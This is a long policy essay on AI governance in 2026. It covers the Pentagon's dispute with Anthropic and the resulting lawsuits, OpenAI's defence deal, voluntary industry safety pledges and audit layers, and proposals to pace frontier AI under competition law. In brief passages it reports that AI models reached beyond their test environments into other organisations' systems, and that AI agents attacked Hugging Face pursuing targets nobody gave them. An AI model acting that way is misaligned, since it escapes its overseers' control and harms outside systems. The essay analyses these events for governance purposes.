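Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". An agency can often buy the phone location records of a million Americans from a data broker without a warrant. Twenty analysts could study a few hundred of those people closely, but a language model could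 combine the records with public posts and write a profile of every person, and the agency might break no law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

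Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order meant that a firm that sold uniforms to the navy could no longer use Claude for its payroll.

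On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael still sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a saboteur. It also means that Anthropic was still discussing wording. Outsiders do not know how much the last draft would have allowed.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, on several grounds:

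- Retaliation: the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's own memo partly based the company's rising "risk level" on its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Due process: the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, which violates the Fifth Amendment.
- Lack of authority: the procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Anthropic did not fit that description. Nothing in the law let Hegseth forbid contractors' unrelated business with the company.
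- Lack of evidence: Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken little or no action. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a company's right to refuse terms and complain about them in public, but it does not oblige the government to accept any limit on AI.

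Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had paused that appeal to wait for the other case.

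That case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security. The United States was at war with Iran when Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation. In April the judges refused, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

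The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers suppliers that may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority read these as neutral words, meaning roughly to control something and to decline to allow it, and so considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that the majority's reading made any contractor a risk if it was willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon found unreasonable.

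CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its worry follows fairly directly from the ruling. Suppose a firm sells translation software on the condition that nobody uses it in interrogations. The firm already risked losing a sale over that condition, but now the Pentagon might also exclude it as a security risk, even though it stated the condition openly in its contract.

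The courts disagreed partly because the older law refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers any person. But the judges in Washington also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, on which Lin had ruled the other way. They deferred much more to the Pentagon on national security than Lin did, who thought the Pentagon's own documents contradicted its stated reasons. Party loyalty does not fully explain the disagreement. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, is also a Republican appointee, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes.

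On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's judgment, however, prevents it from cutting contractors off from Anthropic altogether and most other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban.

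### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work. Yet the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the clause Anthropic had refused.

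| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
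| Enforcement | Contract only; no view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Cloud only; OpenAI runs its own filters and has cleared staff involved |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons do differ, because Anthropic's ban applied regardless of the law, whereas OpenAI's applies only where an existing rule requires human control. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, from January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and senior officials can authorise weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. OpenAI's clause might not forbid the use of its models in such weapons.

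OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not widen its options by rewriting them. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, and the contract covers only models running in the cloud. This is a reasonable point about a drone that may lose its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still pick the targets and send them to weapons in the field.

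The difference on surveillance is smaller. The February text mostly restated existing law, and after heavy criticism OpenAI negotiated additions within days. These forbid the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which addresses the legal gap that worried Amodei. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for data on Americans that an agency gathers while looking for something else. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include that promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised further doubts about how far it would go for the government.

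OpenAI's best argument is that it can enforce its limits itself. It can run filters on the Pentagon's requests, update them and end the contract after a breach, whereas Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to obey the contract. How much this helps depends on whether a filter can recognise a forbidden use. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether it serves a counter-espionage case or mass surveillance. OpenAI would also have to be willing to confront the Pentagon, which had just tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its market.

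To its credit, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. But having a willing rival made it much easier for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's limits. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and by the evening of the deadline he had signed up OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival.

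### Who should decide

A serious argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in his statement for the institute, he objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

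This view also has practical reasons behind it. A ship's crew under attack from several directions may have only seconds to respond, and its commander would not want to work out what each supplier's model is allowed to do. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because a general should not have to reach a vendor before acting. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

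Both the government and Anthropic appealed to human control, but the government meant that elected people should control the armed forces and their suppliers, while Anthropic meant that a person should control the weapon. These aims are compatible, because an elected government can require a human decision before every lethal attack. But allowing "all lawful uses" leaves that choice to officials unless Congress has made it.

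Anthropic's defenders can also reply that refusing to sell something is not a veto. The Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. This only partly answers Thayer's argument, because the Pentagon could not replace a model quickly. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the transition, during which the military would have depended on a supplier whose terms it rejected.

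On weapons, Anthropic could also argue as a manufacturer about what its product can safely do, much as an aircraft maker certifies a plane up to 40,000 feet without being accused of making defence policy. This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information than its user intended, but its main objection was that the law had fallen behind, a problem that would become more pressing as Claude got better at surveillance. That objection is political, and it is fair to ask why a company should settle the matter.

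The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic's right to speak and refuse by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). But EFF also argues that statutes should set the limits on surveillance, because people's privacy should not depend on negotiations between a company executive and a government official. EFF thus accepts the government's premise that elected representatives should decide, and applies it to Congress as well as the president. A statute would also remove the competitive problem, since the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by changing suppliers.

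EFF's solution has the weakness that it depends on Congress. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never passed it. By July 2026 a draft of the next annual defence bill would have forbidden the Pentagon to designate an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. That would protect companies that set limits, but the bill would not set any limits of its own. International talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty either. Until legislators act, company terms may be the only limits on some uses, and a company can easily withdraw them, as Google did when it deleted its list.

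### What Anthropic lost and gained

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The largest known contract was eight months into its two-year term. If the Pentagon had planned to spend the full $200 million evenly, about $133 million was left. That is an upper limit for this contract, because the Pentagon had not committed to spending it all.

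Indirect losses are harder to estimate. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. The company predicted that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that forecast to persuade a judge, and she blocked the measures after four weeks, so the actual loss is probably much smaller. A reasonable guess is some hundreds of millions of dollars so far, and the loss will grow if defence contractors drop Claude because of the September ruling.

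Anthropic also gained from the dispute. The weekend after the ban, its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it in both courts, which suggests that the dispute helped its reputation among people it would like to hire. The dispute evidently didn't scare off investors, who by April valued Anthropic above OpenAI, though the quality of its models explains that valuation better than its stand against the Pentagon does.

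Anthropic kept the limits it had written into its terms before the dispute began. In February it turned down a clear offer, even though Hegseth had warned it of the consequences of refusing, and its closest rival took the business. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever it had signed, so accepting might not have protected the company for long.

Anthropic could hold to its limits partly because the government still wanted its technology. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it, according to news reports cited in an August order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A smaller company with one big government customer and no comparable model would have had much less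 reason to expect the customer to come back.

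## Joint pledges by companies, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits because OpenAI was ready to sign the same day. If every leading AI company had promised to keep the same limits, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier. In theory, a joint pledge can let each company keep a safeguard without fearing that its rivals will drop theirs.

In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to keep a safety test, each expects 47 if both keep it and 17 if neither does, so both have good reason to sign a pledge to keep it. But a firm that signs and then secretly drops the test still gains 11.4. Suppose it would lose 30 if caught, because customers and staff would leave. The pledge then deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is above 38%, since 38% of 30 is 11.4. A pledge barely changes the firms' incentives if there is no effective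 check on it, or if nobody minds when it is broken.

AI companies have made three major joint pledges to governments since 2023.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | 29 September 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies, all American |
| Main duties | Eight, including outside testing, protection of model weights and marking of AI content | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and keep to it | Four layers of control and audit |
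| Deadline | None; immediate effect | February 2025 for the framework | None announced |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody in particular | An outside auditor for each company |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge, to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to let staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models, to share information about risks, and to guard the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to pay people who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and report what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments, which were vaguer, were to research risks to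 society and to use AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The pledge covered less than the list suggests. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so the leading company had to do all the extra work and a company that matched GPT-4 a year later had to do none. This was an odd way to relieve competitive pressure, since a leader worries most about the rivals close behind it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which gave companies behind the leader some duties.

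### What the scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their word. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 items, each taken word for word from the text, such as having a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an item if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

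The average score was 53%, or about 16 items out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero, and must have averaged about half the available points.

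Early signatories tended to score higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All six members scored at least 60%. Their scores may not mean that cooperation makes companies behave better, because the members are also large firms with staff to write policy documents. Membership itself probably earned points too, since one of the items was taking part in a forum for sharing information.

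These scores can be too low or too high. A company with 20 people watching for insider theft would score 0 if it kept quiet about them, while one that published a paragraph about a programme that barely exists would score 1. Secrecy could reasonably explain some of the zeros on weight security, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

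OpenAI illustrates the opposite error. It ranked first in the study, but Reuters reported in 2026 that some of its employees had been complaining since before the release of ChatGPT that outsiders could steal the company's secrets too easily. The study measured what OpenAI published, so the top score doesn't rule out the weakness those employees described.

A high score would not show that the pledge had made a difference, either, because several of the companies were already testing their models with outside experts and paying people who found flaws before July 2023. To measure the pledge's effect, the researchers would have needed to know what each company did before signing, or to compare the signatories with similar firms that had not signed. They recommended that companies publish a report about six months after making any such pledge, saying what they had done to keep it and what they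 had changed.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers fewer companies but relies on judgement as well as disclosure. Independent experts grade each company on its public documents and its answers to a questionnaire from the institute. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI each got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might match or surpass people. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in low grades, and a company that declines to answer the questionnaire may look worse than it is. Still, the index and the study of the 2023 pledge both found very large differences between companies that had signed the same promises.

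### Seoul and its deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the second pledge, which had a deadline, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from several continents, including Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. It was the only one of the three pledges to include a Chinese developer. Other companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

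Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

The deadline seems to have prompted many of the signatories to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all released frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is the best evidence that a joint pledge has changed what AI companies do. But a year later, Williams and Freund's count for GovAI found only 12 companies with a framework, including Anthropic, so at least 8 of the 20 signatories had still not published one.

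Musk's xAI published a draft in time for Paris and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025. The delay had few consequences for the company, and a year later Musk signed the next pledge at the White House.

The promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous has proved weaker than the promise to publish. Anthropic signed the first promise in Seoul, then in February 2026 withdrew its own general promise to pause. The Seoul text lets each company choose its thresholds, and Anthropic no longer has one that would require it to stop. A promise that a company can satisfy by moving its own threshold gives its rivals very little reassurance.

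Governments also had trouble getting companies to keep a promise to allow outside testing. At the first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models. The magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

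### Four layers of control

By September 2026 the companies had a more urgent reason to make a pledge, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. President Trump invited the heads of the industry to the White House on 29 September, during the second of OpenAI's pauses. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the industry signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title just means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.

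The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether managers fix the faults it finds.
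3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

Large banks have organised their risk management in much this way for decades. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed something close to the second and fourth layers, with an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and is independent of senior managers. At OpenAI in 2026, the employees who warned about poor monitoring took their concerns to executives who wanted to release models on time. An independent audit team could have taken the same concerns directly to the board.

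The first layer also improves on the 2023 commitments because it covers models in training as well as products. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an auditor who looked only at released products would have missed them.

But the banks' system depends on a good deal of law. Accounting standards determine what an auditor must check, regulators inspect the auditors, and a company that publishes false accounts can face prosecution. AI has no agreed equivalent of accounting standards. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, but had not written them when they signed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company with 40 safety controls could hire a reputable auditor to examine only the ten best. The auditor's report would be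 accurate, and the company could truthfully say it had passed an independent audit.

The fourth layer will also vary with who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can ultimately replace any director who serves on its committee. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee with power to stop a release, and Anthropic was already publishing outside reviews by METR. Because these two companies had already done the most, the accord calls for the least change from them, which may be why they could sign it so easily. It probably calls for the most change from Meta and xAI. Much of the text hardly affects Nvidia's main business, which is selling chips to the others.

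### A promise between rivals

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, though the accord has no court to interpret it. In *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary, Newsweek commented that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms.

A company that breaks a pledge might still face other consequences. US law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke promises no statute required them to make. In 2014, for example, it acted over Snapchat's claim that users' messages disappeared. A regulator could probably act against an AI company that advertised an independent audit that had never taken place, but it would find it much harder to act against one that commissioned a narrow audit and described it vaguely.

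The accord's bigger weakness as a way to calm a race is that each auditor reports to the directors of the company being audited. Amodei cannot read the reports on OpenAI or Google, so he still has to guess whether his rivals are keeping their safeguards. Anthropic's own conditional commitments depend on evidence about those safeguards, so the accord would be far more useful to it if the six companies exchanged at least a summary of the auditors' findings.

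Rivals can check each other directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they nearly agreed to a similar arrangement in 2026. Tests of public models would not have revealed what either company was doing with its unreleased models, which were involved in the worst incidents of that year. But they would at least have given each company some evidence beyond its rival's public statements.

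Some important competitors also did not sign the accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges but not the 2026 accord, and no Chinese company signed it. An American company that wants to lower its standards can still use Chinese competition as an excuse.

### After the signing

The people involved interpreted the accord differently from the start. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports. Zuckerberg stressed that the public must be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

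Ten weeks is too short to set up an audit system, so the lack of many visible results doesn't yet show that the accord has failed. OpenAI's rules of 18 November contain parts of the first layer, but OpenAI wrote them in response to its own accidents and had begun work on them before the accord. METR published further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November, but that practice began in 2025. The best evidence that the accord had an effect would be the name of an outside auditor at Meta or xAI, with a description of what it may inspect.

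Several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles, published in December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The ten principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, call for "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. Companies that had promised outside audits in September thus signed a broader text in December. The two texts do not conflict, but a company can sign general principles much faster than it can arrange an audit, and each new signing may distract attention from whether anyone kept the previous promise.

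### Ethics washing or preparation for law

Critics have said since 2023 that such pledges amount to ethics washing. The Batch, a newsletter for AI developers, wrote in *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* that the first White House commitments were so vague that both sides could declare success "without doing much that they don't already do". Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Common Dreams that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech".

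A low score does not prove ethics washing, because a company that kept only half its promises may still have improved its conduct a great deal. A company with a perfect score might be guilty of it if it had always done what it promised. Judged by whether conduct changed, the 2023 commitments look doubtful, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing beforehand. The Seoul commitments look better, since several companies wrote frameworks they had previously lacked.

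The best defence of pledges is that they can lead to laws. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed this hope in July 2023. Three months later Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report large training runs to the government, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* describes. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul have lasted longer, because California, New York and the EU have since made similar documents compulsory for the largest developers.

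Pledges help legislators. Once 12 companies have published a framework, their lobbyists can hardly argue that writing one is impossible, and officials have real examples to copy. The same could happen with the third layer of the 2026 accord. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require independent outside checks on frontier developers, and six companies have now publicly accepted that such checks are reasonable. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

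The danger is that a government will treat the pledge as a substitute for law. Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and said at the signing that AI companies should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Self-regulation can adapt faster than a statute, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. But it works best when companies can see and punish each other's breaches, and the accord gives them little means of doing either.

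Companies and governments may also disagree about who should write the eventual rules. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework in which they would share some oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them. That seems the right way to treat the accord too. The companies know more than officials about how to monitor a model in training, so it makes sense to let them draft the technical standards. But each company would gain from a standard it already meets, and all of them would gain from one that is cheap to meet.

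## The attempt to slow frontier AI in autumn 2026

The White House accord covers how carefully companies control their models but does not limit how fast they improve them. Dario Amodei had proposed such a limit on 12 September, 17 days before the signing. Rivals, officials and lawyers then argued over whether companies could legally slow down together, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model on its own.

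### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had fanatically pursued targets that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is a guess, though Amodei has access to unreleased models.

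Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He was not asking companies to stop training. He thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the danger.

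His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

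Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the arrangement as permanent.

These evaluators could provide the verification that the joint pledges lacked, because someone inside a rival's offices can see whether a training run has started. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas evaluators such as METR are there at the company's invitation. Readers may also learn little from evaluators who have a right to publish, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic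 showed.

### Allies and critics

Sam Altman agreed within a day that the industry should pace the development of frontier AI, and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly.

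David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He refused to support suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel", or replacing product liability with government approval. He also questioned METR's independence.

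Sacks was right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down by itself, but a company that does so may lose the market to its rival. His advice that the companies "agree" overlooks the fact that competition law may forbid such an agreement between competitors. Liability makes companies more careful, and from 9 December the EU will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and Amodei was worried about damage in the hundreds of billions.

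Other critics distrusted the person making the proposal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei almost conceded this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies are more likely to accept a slowdown that preserves their ranking, so the leader's advantage does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace.

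Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, went further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. Amodei's race to the top assumes the opposite, that such people improve the industry by choosing the most careful employer. If enough of them followed Bengio's advice, the companies would lose scarce talent and probably slow down, but if only a few did, the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a hasty launch. The two OpenAI employees who warned their executives about poor monitoring could do so only because they worked there, although the executives went ahead anyway.

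### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake a third fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and they can charge more for it. A court will normally condemn such an agreement without asking whether it did any good, because agreements to restrict output rarely do. Lawyers call such agreements illegal *per se*. In less obvious cases, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

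An agreement to improve products more slowly can also harm customers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI companies would say they are delaying dangerous capabilities, whereas the carmakers were delaying a safeguard, but a company that wanted a rest from expensive competition could make the same argument.

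*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies the law to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had described.

| Way of pausing | Example | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A company delays a model without any understanding with its rivals | Low |
| By agreement | Several companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails a safety test | High; a court may treat it as an output restriction |
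| Through a shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help the companies' case |
| Required by law | Congress orders developers to pause | None for obeying |

Two firms that negotiate a conditional commitment, the arrangement that the race models support, may therefore be breaking American law. Pausing alone is legally safe, but it is the choice that harms a firm most if its rival carries on.

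Felstead thinks that most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. A slowdown is harder to defend, even under that standard. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price, on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. Companies that say they must slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

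Amodei had seen the problem and asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety matters. Governments would only have to permit these discussions, not take part in them. The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Permission to exchange information about safety tests is a much smaller request than permission to slow down together, and officials had good reason to treat the two differently.

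An American antitrust waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and the only similar protection it offers for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

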